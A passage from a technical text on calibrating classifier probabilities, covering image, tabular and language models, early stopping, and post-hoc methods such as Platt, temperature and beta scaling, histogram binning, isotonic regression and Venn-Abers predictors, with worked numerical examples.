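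Four years later, *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. This time the more accurate models were underconfident.

The way such models are now trained probably contributes to the miscalibration. Label smoothing, a common technique, replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with about 0.9 and spreads the rest over the other classes. The training loss is then lowest at a score of 0.9, even for an image that the network never gets wrong, so training no longer pushes the logits to grow without limit. Techniques that blend two training images and their labels have a similar effect. Most of ConvNeXt's error was in the overall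 scale of its logits, because dividing them all by a single number (temperature scaling) cut the ECE from 0.094 to 0.016.

Networks also usually lose accuracy faster than confidence on unfamiliar images, which worsens the calibration of an overconfident model and improves that of an underconfident one. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, the ECE of the newer models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer models' underconfidence offset the error introduced by the shift, much as two errors cancel in forests whose reliability diagram follows the diagonal by accident. Correcting the underconfidence first leaves the other error in place. Hekler and colleagues found that, on the two most severe levels of artificial corruption, temperature scaling left EVA with an ECE 0.018 and 0.034 higher than without it.

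The ImageNet results did not carry over to four collections of medical images (X-ray, ultrasound, skin photographs and retinal scans). Convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers on all four, regardless of generation, which is the opposite of what Minderer and colleagues' ranking would suggest.

### When to stop training

Practitioners usually train a network or boosted model for many rounds, compute the validation loss after each one, and keep the version with the lowest loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) argues that this picks the wrong version.

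Of the three parts of the loss, a later correction can lower only the calibration loss. Berta and colleagues call the sum of the other two the refinement error. Calibration loss and refinement error need not reach their minimum at the same time. Take two invented checkpoints from one training run:

| | Refinement error | Calibration loss | Validation loss | Loss after a perfect correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
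| Epoch 50 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Epoch 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Ordinary early stopping keeps the model from epoch 50, but someone who plans to recalibrate the scores is better off keeping the one from epoch 100. The later model discriminates better, and its larger fault, miscalibration, can be corrected afterwards. Guo and colleagues' training run showed this pattern, with test error still falling after the log loss had begun to rise.

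To use this, one needs an estimate of refinement error during training. Berta and colleagues prove that for a proper loss it equals the lowest loss that any function of the scores could reach:

refinement error = min over g of the loss of g(score).

Calibration loss is the part of a classifier's loss that the best possible correction to its scores would remove. One early-stopping method therefore fits a simple correction to the validation scores after each epoch, using temperature scaling for neural networks, and records the loss that remains. It keeps the epoch with the lowest remaining loss and applies the correction to that epoch's model. A more flexible correction would come closer to the true minimum but would also overfit the validation set, so the method uses a single parameter.

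Two image networks were trained ten times on each of three collections, always with temperature scaling at the end, so the comparison concerns only which epoch to keep. On CIFAR-100, changing how the epoch was chosen lowered average test log loss from 1.015 to 0.983 for a ResNet and from 0.798 to 0.771 for a wider one, about 3% in each case, while accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%. On the house-number images there was hardly any difference. For XGBoost and two kinds of network on 196 tabular datasets, the benefit became clear only above about 10,000 cases, where the validation set has about 1,600. Below that, the estimate is noisy and plain validation loss works at least as well.

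Berta and colleagues also show that the separation occurs in logistic regression, not just in deep networks. The direction of the weight vector determines how well the scores distinguish the classes, and its length determines how extreme they are. The amount of regularisation that gives the best direction generally does not give the right length. In their calculations with many features, calibration loss reaches its minimum first when all features are about equally informative, and refinement error does so first when a few good features are mixed with many poor ones. Choosing the regularisation by refinement error lowered the loss by 2% in one typical example and by up to 25% in extreme ones.

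A model selected for its low refinement error can be much more miscalibrated than the one ordinary early stopping would keep, so it needs to be recalibrated before use.

### Pretrained models for tables

Tabular foundation models avoid repeated passes over the user's data. TabPFN, TabICL and Mitra are transformers pretrained on large numbers of simulated tables. At prediction time, the network takes the user's training cases as part of its input and outputs probabilities for new cases without changing any weights.

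There is good reason to expect calibrated scores from TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on simulated tables. Its pretraining loss is the log loss on held-out rows of each table, so memorising a table doesn't help. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* that minimising this loss amounts to matching the ideal probability given the training cases. The guarantee holds for tables like the simulated ones, but a real table may differ from them.

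TabPFN and TabICL have had good but not exceptional calibration on real data. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.043 for TabPFN and 0.042 for TabICL over 49 datasets, though some of that error must be binning noise. Both came just behind CatBoost in Manokhin's ranking by absolute Z.

Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, avoided the noise by simulating patients whose true risks were known. The comparison model was a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps it stable when events are few. With 200 training patients and a 10% event rate, the regression was overconfident, with a median calibration slope of 0.72 to 0.75. TabICLv2 was less overconfident, at 0.83 to 0.85, and TabPFN-3.5 was slightly underconfident, with medians of 1.02 to 1.19 over samples of 200 and 500. Even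 with 3,000 patients, the regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 each came close to the true risks on average, in both intercept and slope, in only 63% to 83% of samples at event rates of 10% and 30%, and in 35% to 50% at 3%.

TabICLv2 did much worse at that size, in good part because its developers divide the logits by 0.9 before the softmax. This makes every score more extreme, so a risk of 3% becomes 2.1%. In the simulations with a true rate of 3% and 3,000 patients, its average prediction was too low by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. When Ebrahim changed the divisor to 1 at a 10% event rate, the average gap from the true risk fell by up to 0.0065, roughly half of the total. Setting TabPFN's divisor to 0.9 made its scores worse.

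Models such as TabPFN can also replace the last layer of another network. Zhang and colleagues fed the internal features of image, text and audio networks to TabPFN and to eight ordinary classifiers. At a representative setting, TabPFN's ECE was 2.1 to 5.3 times lower than the average of the other eight, at equal or better accuracy. Several of those eight are known to be badly calibrated, which raises their average, but TabPFN also had the best average rank. In networks that the researchers had first fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the task at hand, replacing the trained last layer with TabPFN improved calibration and kept accuracy competitive. Much of the overconfidence therefore arises in the final step from features to logits, where training can most easily enlarge the scores.

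### Language models used as classifiers

A language model outputs a softmax distribution over possible next words or word pieces. It can be used as a classifier by giving it a question with lettered options and reading off the probabilities of the letters. These probabilities are scores like those of any other classifier, and two quite different kinds of training shape them.

Pretraining passes over a vast body of text about once, so the model has little chance to memorise it, and the log loss on the training text is close to the loss on new text. Berta and colleagues cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 among the evidence that large models trained this way are approximately calibrated. Fine-tuning returns to small datasets and repeated passes. Berta and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models lost their calibration during fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues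 cite earlier work in which confidence rose throughout fine-tuning whether or not the answers were correct. Choosing when to stop by the loss after correction seems to help here too, since one of the three studies improved instruction tuning by choosing the checkpoint this way.

Training by reward adds a cause that has nothing to do with overfitting. Suppose that on questions of a certain kind option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%, and that the pretrained model gives A exactly 0.7. If the model now earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and picks A with probability p, its expected reward is

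0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,

which is highest at p = 1. The reward is not a proper scoring rule. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, which limits the damage without removing it. If the penalty is 0.2 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pretrained probabilities, the best log-odds for A are the original ones plus 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, and the score rises from 0.70 to 0.95. The model still prefers A, and is still right 70% of the time. Human ratings are a messier reward than this, and they may favour confident answers or hedged ones, so the size and even the direction of the shift has to be measured for each model.

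## Platt scaling, temperature scaling and beta calibration

Post-hoc calibration learns a function that turns a trained model's scores into better probabilities without changing the model. Platt scaling, temperature scaling and beta calibration each fit a single function with one to three parameters to the whole range of scores. They need little data, but each can correct only the distortions its formula can represent.

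### Platt's method

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary and outputs a number s that is positive on one side and negative on the other. It can be any real number, so it isn't a probability. Platt (1999) left the training of the SVM unchanged and added a sigmoid on top. In *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, the probability of the positive class is

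p = 1 / (1 + exp(As + B)).

Platt scaling maps a score s to a probability p whose log-odds are −As − B, a straight line in s. It fits A and B by maximising the likelihood of the labels in a calibration set, which is the same as minimising log loss. A is negative when higher scores go with more positives. If s is itself a log-odds, this is the regression that defines the calibration slope, and Platt scaling applies the fitted line as a correction.

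A sigmoid is exactly right if the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same variance σ². With means μ₁ for the positives and μ₀ for the negatives, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of p = s(μ₁ − μ₀)/σ² + constant,

because the terms in s² cancel. If the variances differ, a term in s² remains, and beyond some point a higher score means a lower probability. Platt's SVM scores were far from normal. Their distributions looked exponential, which also leads to a sigmoid, so he fitted the sigmoid directly and skipped the distributions. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, bring the squared term back. They show that if a logistic regression separates two normal classes with different variances, the ideal correction is quadratic in the log-odds.

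The calibration set has to be separate from the training set. For example, many of the training cases that fix an SVM's boundary get a score of exactly 1 or −1, which new cases almost never do. Platt suggested holding out 30% of the data or using three-fold cross-validation. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana pool the held-out scores from the three folds and fit one sigmoid to them. Silva Filho and colleagues describe a version that keeps all three models, each with its own sigmoid, and averages their probabilities.

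### What the softened targets prevent

Platt didn't fit the sigmoid to labels of 1 and 0. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative calibration cases, he used the targets

t₊ = (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) and t₋ = 1 / (N₋ + 2).

These are the Laplace corrections for a pure leaf of N₊ positives and a pure leaf of N₋ negatives.

Softened targets matter most when the scores separate the calibration cases perfectly, as with the earlier model that gives 0.6 to every positive case and 0.4 to every negative one. With labels of 1 and 0, the fitted slope grows without limit and pushes the corrected scores toward 1 and 0, even if the calibration set has only ten cases of each class. For a set of that size, the softened targets are 11/12 and 1/12. The best slope on the log-odds scale is then 5.9, and the corrected scores are 0.92 and 0.08.

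Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, prove that a finite best fit always exists with these targets. Both targets lie strictly between 0 and 1, so a sigmoid that maps any score to exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite loss. They also show that the problem is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best fit. Platt's own pseudocode contained a bug in the loss calculation, and even after Lin and colleagues fixed it, the code produced an average of 589 overflow errors per fit on one of their two datasets. Their replacement algorithm produced no overflow errors.

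With larger calibration sets, the softening has little effect. In the five-bin example, with 358 positives and 642 negatives, the softened targets are 0.997 and 0.002, and they lower the fitted slope by less than 0.02. Many implementations omit the softening, as Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) note in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*. This is harmless unless the calibration set is small or the classes separate cleanly.

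### Log-odds or probabilities as the input

Platt designed the sigmoid for scores that can take any real value. Most classifiers output a number between 0 and 1, and there are two ways to feed it in:

log-odds of p = a + b × (log-odds of the score), or

log-odds of p = c + w × (the score itself).

The log-odds version includes the identity function (a = 0, b = 1), so it can leave a calibrated model unchanged. No choice of c and w gives the identity in the probability version, because the log-odds of a score are not a linear function of the score.

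The damage is easy to calculate. Take a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and fit the probability version with unlimited data. The best fit is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−5.2 × (score − 0.5))).

Platt scaling fitted to raw probabilities that are already calibrated can turn a correct 0.01 into 0.07, a correct 0.30 into 0.26 and a correct 0.99 into 0.93. The average error in this case is 0.027, and more data will not reduce it. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) gives the same warning about estimated probabilities of receiving a treatment.

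The same choice arises with undersampling, which raises all the log-odds of an otherwise perfect model by log(1/β), where β is the fraction of negatives kept. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford show that Platt scaling on the log-odds removes this shift exactly, with b = 1 and a = log β (−3.5 for β = 0.03), but Platt scaling on the probabilities can't. Using the probabilities by mistake is hard to notice, because the uncorrected scores are so far too high that even the wrong sigmoid improves them.

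They also prove that the probability version is exactly right, with or without undersampling, if the model's scores are squeezed towards 0.5 in a way that makes the reliability curve a sigmoid in the score. This is the S shape of an underconfident classifier. In a 2023 simulation study they cite, however, log-odds generally gave better calibration. They recommend log-odds with a smooth curve instead of a straight line, unless there is good reason to expect the S shape.

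In CalArena, where the probability version follows scikit-learn's implementation, it made classical tabular models worse on average than no correction.

Random forests often output exactly 0 or 1, which makes the log-odds infinite, so the software has to cut them off at some limit. The package by Berta and colleagues cuts the logarithm off at about −90. With that limit, one positive case scored 0 adds about 90 to the summed log loss, while all 1,000 cases of the five-bin example add up to 394. The fit will flatten the whole curve to reduce the loss from that one case. A forest of 500 voting trees can't output a probability between 0 and 0.002 anyway, so cutting its scores off at 0.001 and 0.999 is safer.

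### The five-bin example on the log-odds scale

The mean scores of the five bins are 0.08, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.88, with log-odds of −2.44, −0.85, 0, 0.85 and 1.99. The observed frequencies of 0.05, 0.22, 0.52, 0.80 and 0.96 have log-odds of −2.94, −1.27, 0.08, 1.39 and 3.18. Each observed log-odds has a variance of about 1 / (n f(1 − f)), where n is the number of cases in the bin and f the observed frequency. Weighted least squares, with the inverse of this variance as the weight, gives

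log-odds of p = 0.11 + 1.36 × (log-odds of the score).

Maximum likelihood on the 1,000 cases gives almost the same line, with an intercept of 0.11 and a slope of 1.37.

For a score of 0.70, the line gives log-odds of 0.11 + 1.36 × 0.85 = 1.27, which converts to a probability of 0.78. A score of 0.88 becomes 0.94. The observed frequencies were 0.80 and 0.96, so the correction removes most of the error. It does less well at the low end, where 0.30 becomes 0.26 against an observed 0.22, and 0.08 becomes 0.04 against an observed 0.05.

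The expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.054 to 0.019. The Brier score falls by 0.0033, and a perfect correction would lower it by 0.0038 on these cases. The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic drops from 24.4 to 4.0. The test has three degrees of freedom this time because the two parameters were fitted to the same cases. The p-value is 0.26, so noise can explain the remaining gaps.

The same fit provides a test of calibration. Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, compare the likelihood of the fitted line with the likelihood of the identity. If the scores are calibrated, twice the difference in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution, with two degrees of freedom when there are two classes. In the example this statistic is 24.0, which gives a p-value of about 6 in a million. The test needs no bins, but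 it requires a family of corrections that contains the identity.

### Beta calibration

Scores between 0 and 1 can't be normally distributed, since the normal distribution has no limits. Beta calibration, which Kull, Silva Filho and Flach introduced in 2017, assumes a beta distribution in each class instead. Its density is proportional to

s^(α − 1) × (1 − s)^(β − 1),

where α and β control how the scores pile up near 1 and near 0. Dividing the density for the positives by the density for the negatives and taking logarithms leaves

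log-odds of p = a ln s − b ln(1 − s) + c.

Here a is the positives' α minus the negatives' α, b is the negatives' β minus the positives' β, and c collects the constants. The fit is an ordinary logistic regression with ln s and −ln(1 − s) as the two inputs.

Beta calibration with a = b is Platt scaling on the log-odds, and with a = b = 1 and c = 0 it is the identity. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes temperature scaling as a special case of Platt scaling on the log-odds, and this form of Platt scaling as a special case of beta calibration.

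When the log-odds of the score rise by a small amount, the log-odds of p rise by a(1 − s) + bs times as much. The local slope is therefore a at the bottom of the scale and b at the top. With both above 1 the curve is an S, and with both below 1 it is the inverted S that corrects an overconfident classifier. Silva Filho and colleagues count the inverted S among the advantages of beta calibration over Platt scaling, but that is true only if Platt scaling takes probabilities as its input. When Platt scaling is applied to log-odds, any slope below 1 produces an inverted S. Beta calibration differs from that version in allowing asymmetry, so it can stretch the high scores and leave the low ones unchanged.

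The five-bin example calls for this. The weighted fit gives a = 0.98, b = 1.98 and c = −0.68, so the slope is about 1 near the bottom and about 2 near the top. The table compares it with the two sigmoids:

| Score | Observed frequency | Sigmoid on log-odds | Sigmoid on probabilities | Beta calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | no bin | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.006 |
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
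| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The sigmoid on probabilities (ECE 0.008) fits slightly better than beta calibration (0.009) and much better than the sigmoid on log-odds (0.019). This is the S-shaped case, for which the sigmoid on probabilities is the right choice. But all three fits are statistically compatible with the 1,000 cases, and their estimates for a case scored 0.01 differ by a factor of 15. Work on rare events needs calibration cases in that range, because otherwise the choice of formula will determine the estimate.

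### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues brought into common use in 2017, divides all the logits of a network by one positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T).

With two classes, the log-odds are (z₁ − z₂) / T, so temperature scaling is Platt scaling on the log-odds with a slope of 1/T and no intercept. Scores become less extreme when T is above 1 and more extreme when it is below 1. Silva Filho and colleagues print the temperature scaling formula with a stray minus sign, which would reverse the order of the classes.

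Temperature scaling multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, which keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

The network from the earlier softmax example ended with logits of 6, 3 and 0 and a top score of 0.95, but it was right on only 70% of new cases. A temperature of 2.2 gives the lowest log loss on these cases, reducing it from 0.95 to 0.69 and lowering the top score to 0.75. The top score stays above 70% because the third class, which never occurs in this example, still gets 5%, and one parameter can't both lower the top score to 0.70 and remove the third class.

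If the network classifies every calibration case correctly, the best T is 0 and all scores become 0 or 1. Berta and colleagues prevent this by smoothing the labels, much as Platt did. They also found a convergence bug in the original 2017 code during their comparison. Over 1,365 tabular experiments, that code raised the average log loss by 0.028, while a version that converged lowered it by 0.015. The original developers have since fixed the bug.

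Temperature scaling can be applied to random forests by using the logarithms of their scores as logits, although Vennos and colleagues consider the method unusable because forests have no logits. In a softmax model, the log scores differ from the logits only by a constant shared by all classes, and the softmax cancels that constant for any T. Scores of exactly 0 need care because their logarithm is undefined.

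### Curves that these corrections can't follow

A correction leaves a score unchanged where its curve crosses the diagonal, so the errors a method can correct depend on where its curve can cross. For two classes, the temperature scaling curve always crosses at 0.5. This is a weakness for random forests when positives are rare, because averaging pulls the scores towards the rate of positives rather than towards 0.5.

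Suppose the base rate is 10% and a forest preserves 80% of every true difference from it. Cases with true probabilities of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.50 then score 0.036, 0.18 and 0.42. A temperature that lowers 0.036 to 0.02 also lowers 0.42 to 0.41, away from the correct 0.50. Platt scaling on the log-odds has an intercept, so the score it leaves unchanged doesn't have to be 0.5. With a slope of 1.31 and an intercept of 0.42, it maps 0.036 to 0.02 and 0.42 to 0.50, but it maps 0.18 to 0.17 instead of the correct 0.20.

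A beta calibration curve can cross the diagonal at most twice. A sigmoid fitted to probabilities can cross it up to three times, but it always lies above the diagonal near 0 and below it near 1, whatever the data.

Silva Filho and colleagues trained a small neural network on 10,000 artificial cases. It was underconfident below 0.1 and above 0.65 and mostly overconfident in between, so its reliability curve began below the diagonal and ended above it. Platt scaling applied to its probabilities made calibration worse in several regions. Beta calibration helped above 0.6 but could not follow the whole curve. In the same tests, Platt scaling also did little for an overconfident classifier.

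None of these methods can reduce the grouping loss, because they use only the score. *Probability Calibration Trees* (Leathart, Frank and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by splitting the cases on their features and fitting a separate logistic correction in each region where that helps. Across 32 datasets, this method had a lower root-mean-square error on average than Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

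### Vector, matrix and structured matrix scaling

With many classes, a single temperature may be too blunt. In a three-class test by Silva Filho and colleagues, it improved two of the classes for scores between 0.1 and 0.4 and made the calibration worse elsewhere, because it treats every class alike. The natural extensions give the correction more parameters:

| Method | New logit of class k | Parameters | With 100 classes |
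|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | zₖ / T | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | vₖzₖ + bₖ | 2K | 200 |
| Matrix scaling | Σ Wₖⱼzⱼ + bₖ | K(K + 1) | 10,100 |

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and intercept. Matrix scaling also lets the logit of one class affect the score of another, which can help if a network regularly confuses cats with dogs. Both can change the predicted class, so accuracy may go up or down. Dirichlet calibration, the multiclass form of beta calibration, is matrix scaling applied to the logarithms of the scores, with a penalty on the intercepts and on the weights between different classes.

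Matrix scaling is a second classifier with K inputs and K classes, trained on a small calibration set. When it has more parameters than the data can determine, it can separate the calibration cases almost perfectly by fitting chance patterns in them. The log loss on those cases then keeps falling as the weights grow, as it does for a network that has memorised its training set. New cases don't share these patterns, and some get a probability of almost zero for their true class.

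For a 110-layer ResNet on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, Berta and colleagues found that unregularised matrix scaling raised the test log loss by 35, while temperature scaling lowered it by 0.60. For comparison, giving every class a probability of 1% has a log loss of only 4.6. On CIFAR-10, where matrix scaling has 110 parameters, it lowered the loss by 0.146, almost as much as temperature scaling did (0.149).

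Structured matrix scaling keeps all the parameters of matrix scaling but penalizes them. It first applies temperature scaling, which brings the logits of models with high and low confidence to a common scale. It then fits a matrix that starts from the identity, with separate penalties on changes to the diagonal, on the weights between classes and on the intercepts. Each penalty grows with the number of parameters in its group and shrinks as the calibration set grows. The result therefore stays close to temperature scaling when the calibration set is small and approaches full matrix scaling as the set grows.

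On the same ResNet, this lowered the log loss by 0.608, barely more than temperature scaling did. On the much older LeNet, it lowered the log loss by 0.273. Temperature scaling, which fits only a single temperature, lowered it by 0.134, about half as much.

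## Isotonic regression, histogram binning and Venn-Abers predictors

Unlike Platt scaling and beta calibration, histogram binning and isotonic regression don't assume a formula for the calibration curve. They estimate the frequency of positives directly from groups of calibration cases, so with enough data they can fit shapes that a sigmoid or a beta curve can't. But they reduce a continuous range of scores to a limited number of values.

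### Histogram binning

Zadrozny and Elkan proposed histogram binning in 2001 to correct the scores of a naive Bayes classifier. Gupta and Ramdas describe the procedure:

1. Sort the calibration cases by score and cut them into B bins with equal numbers of cases.
2. Compute the share of positives in each bin.
3. Give every new case the share of the bin that its score falls into.

The five-bin example uses bins of equal width instead of equal count. With those bins, new scores of 0.21 and 0.39 would both become 0.22, and a score of 0.19 would become 0.05.

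The method comes with a guarantee that holds for any classifier and any shape of miscalibration. Gupta and Ramdas prove that, with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of n calibration cases, every output of the corrected classifier lies within

ε = √( log(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

of the true frequency of positives among the cases that receive it. (⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down.) The calibration cases and the new cases must be independent draws from the same population, and the formula applies to a slight variant that leaves the cases on the bin edges out of the averages. Zadrozny and Elkan's original version adds 1/⌊n/B⌋ to ε. For α = 0.1, ε is 0.11 with 1,000 cases and 5 bins, 0.07 with 5,000 cases and 10 bins, and 0.06 with 20,000 cases and 22 bins.

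Gupta and Ramdas show that the procedure can use the same cases to place the edges and to compute the frequencies without overfitting, because once the edges are known, the cases between two of them behave like fresh draws from that range of scores. Earlier proofs avoided reusing cases by splitting the calibration set in two, which wastes data. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, with 1,000 calibration cases and ten bins, the error was at most 0.05 for about 79% of test cases without the split and for 63% with it.

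The bound is conservative. With ten bins, it requires 1,500 calibration cases to keep the error within 0.1 for 90% of cases, but 500 were enough on the credit data.

Platt scaling and temperature scaling can't offer a similar guarantee. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that no one-to-one correction of continuous scores can guarantee a low calibration error for every possible population, however large the calibration set. If each score occurs only once, the data can't rule out that the true frequency differs sharply between scores of 0.7311 and 0.7312. Binning gives both scores the same output, so only their pooled frequency matters, which a sample can estimate.

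Pooling also throws information away. Take a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its AUROC is 0.833, and binning lowers it by 1/(3B²), to 0.830 with ten bins, 0.820 with five and 0.750 with two. The Brier score rises for two reasons, the differences lost inside the bins and the noise in the estimated frequencies:

increase ≈ 1/(12B²) + B/(6n).

| Bins | Lost inside bins | Noise, 1,000 cases | Total |
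|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.0008 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 0.0033 | 0.0035 |
| 50 | 0.0000 | 0.0083 | 0.0084 |

The best number of bins here is the cube root of n, which is 10 for 1,000 cases and 27 for 20,000. Even then, a mildly miscalibrated model can easily lose more from binning than it gains, since a perfect correction of the five-bin example lowered its Brier score by only 0.0038.

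Kumar and colleagues' scaling-binning variant reduces the noise by fitting a sigmoid first, then outputting the average of the sigmoid's values in each bin instead of the share of positives. According to Gupta and Ramdas's summary of the theory, the number of cases it needs grows only with the logarithm of B. But the guarantee is relative to the sigmoid, so if the sigmoid has the wrong shape, the binned version keeps the error.

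### Isotonic regression and the pooling algorithm

In 2002 Zadrozny and Elkan proposed a second method, isotonic regression, which does not require choosing bins. It assumes only that the frequency of positives never falls as the score rises, and it picks the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on the calibration cases. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, define it as the non-decreasing function with the highest likelihood. Both definitions give the same curve, so one fit minimises both the Brier score and the log loss. A CORP diagram plots the same curve to assess scores rather than change them.

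The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the curve. It starts by giving each calibration case its own label as its value, then looks for neighbours where the lower-scored group has the higher value. It merges such a pair, gives the merged group its share of positives, and repeats until no violation is left. (Cases with identical scores start out in one group.)

Take eight cases with scores 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8, and labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1:

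| Step | Values in score order |
|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Merge cases 3 and 4 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Merge cases 5 and 6 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 |

In the first row, case 3 has a higher value than case 4, so they merge into a group with one positive out of two. Cases 5 and 6 do the same. The two groups now have equal values, which is allowed, and the algorithm stops.

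The fitted values can also be found geometrically, by plotting the running number of positives against the running number of cases. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) uses this method for fast computation. In the example, the points go from (0, 0) to (2, 0), then zigzag up to (6, 2) and end at (8, 4). A string stretched tightly underneath them runs straight from (0, 0) to (2, 0), then to (6, 2), then to (8, 4). The slopes of its three pieces, 0, 0.5 and 1, are the fitted values.

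The number of steps in an isotonic fit adapts to the data and can grow with the calibration set. Van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, cite a result that the mean squared calibration error then shrinks like n to the power −2/3, where n is the number of calibration cases. The typical error therefore shrinks like n to the power −1/3, so halving it takes about eight times as many cases.

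The algorithm assigns values only at the calibration scores, so the user needs a rule for scores in between. For a new score of 0.65, halfway between a case with value 0.5 and one with value 1, linear interpolation gives 0.75. Copying the nearest case, as Vovk and Petej did in their experiments, gives 0.5, because they break ties toward the lower score. With thousands of cases the rule hardly matters, but here it changes the prediction by 0.25.

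### Infinite log loss and tied scores

In the example, every new case scored below 0.2 gets a probability of exactly 0, and every one scored above 0.7 gets exactly 1. One negative case at 0.75 makes the log loss infinite. Larger samples have the same problem, because the lowest group contains only negatives unless the lowest-scored case happens to be positive, and the highest group contains only positives unless the highest-scored case happens to be negative. If 5% of the cases in the range assigned a probability of 0 are really positive, then 100 new cases from that range include at least one positive 99.4% of the time.

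Vovk and Petej fitted isotonic regression to the training scores of six classifiers on nine small datasets, and the average log loss was infinite for all 54 combinations. Using held-out calibration data doesn't prevent this. When Vovk and colleagues trained six classifiers on 4,000 cases from a census dataset and calibrated them on another 1,000, the log loss was infinite for all six.

Software can limit the outputs to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999, but the choice of range is arbitrary and affects the log loss. A tidier remedy, suggested to Vovk and colleagues by a reviewer, is to add two imaginary calibration cases, a positive one below all the scores and a negative one above them. In the example, the bottom group then has one positive out of three and the top group two out of three, so the outputs become 0.33, 0.5 and 0.67. The correction is large because the example has only eight cases.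 For a bottom group of 500 negatives, the output would be 1/501.

The flat steps also create ties. Scores of 0.3 and 0.6 both become 0.5, which loses a correct ordering if positives really are more common at 0.6.

On the calibration cases themselves, however, isotonic regression raises the AUROC. The original scores in the example rank the positive case above the negative one in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.81. Isotonic regression raises this to 14 out of 16, or 0.88, because the pooled groups contain ranking mistakes, which become ties and count half. Silva Filho and colleagues note that isotonic calibration is also known as the ROC convex hull method. The ROC curve, whose area is the AUROC, plots the share of positives caught against the share of false alarms at each threshold, and pooling fills in its dents. Some dents are noise, though, so a gain in AUROC on the calibration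 set is only weak evidence of a gain on new cases.

Isotonic regression needs scores with a single order from low to high, and scores for three or more classes don't have one. The usual workaround is to fit one curve per class against all the others, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that the rescaled probabilities may no longer be calibrated.

### Smoother versions

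Centred isotonic regression removes most ties. Oron and Flournoy developed it in *Centered Isotonic Regression* (2017) for dose-response studies, where a flat stretch makes no biological sense. It runs the pooling algorithm, shrinks each flat stretch to a single point at its average score, and connects the points with straight lines. In the example, the four cases at 0.5 become one point at a score of 0.45. If the runs of 0 and 1 at the ends stay as they are, the values at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which keeps their original order. The ends still have predictions of exactly 0 and 1, so the log loss can still be infinite.

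Spline calibration replaces the steps with a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. Lucena (2018), in *Spline-Based Probability Calibration*, models the correction directly with a smoothing spline, which balances closeness to the data against curvature. For overconfident models, he transforms the scores first. *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) starts from the cumulative plot, as the string construction does, but fits a smooth curve with a few joints to the running total. The slope of that curve gives the frequency of positives without any bins.

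A spline can fall as well as rise unless the user constrains it to be non-decreasing. This lets it follow a real dip in the frequency, which isotonic regression would flatten, but noise can also make it reverse the ranking of cases. Berta and colleagues found in CalArena that smooth correction functions did better than binning-based ones.

### Venn-Abers predictors

A fitted isotonic curve gives no hint of how much it depends on a handful of cases. Vovk and Petej's method finds out by adding the new case to the data. Since its label is unknown, the method tries both:

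1. Add the new case to the calibration set with label 0, fit isotonic regression, and read off the new case's value, p0.
2. Do the same with label 1 to get p1.

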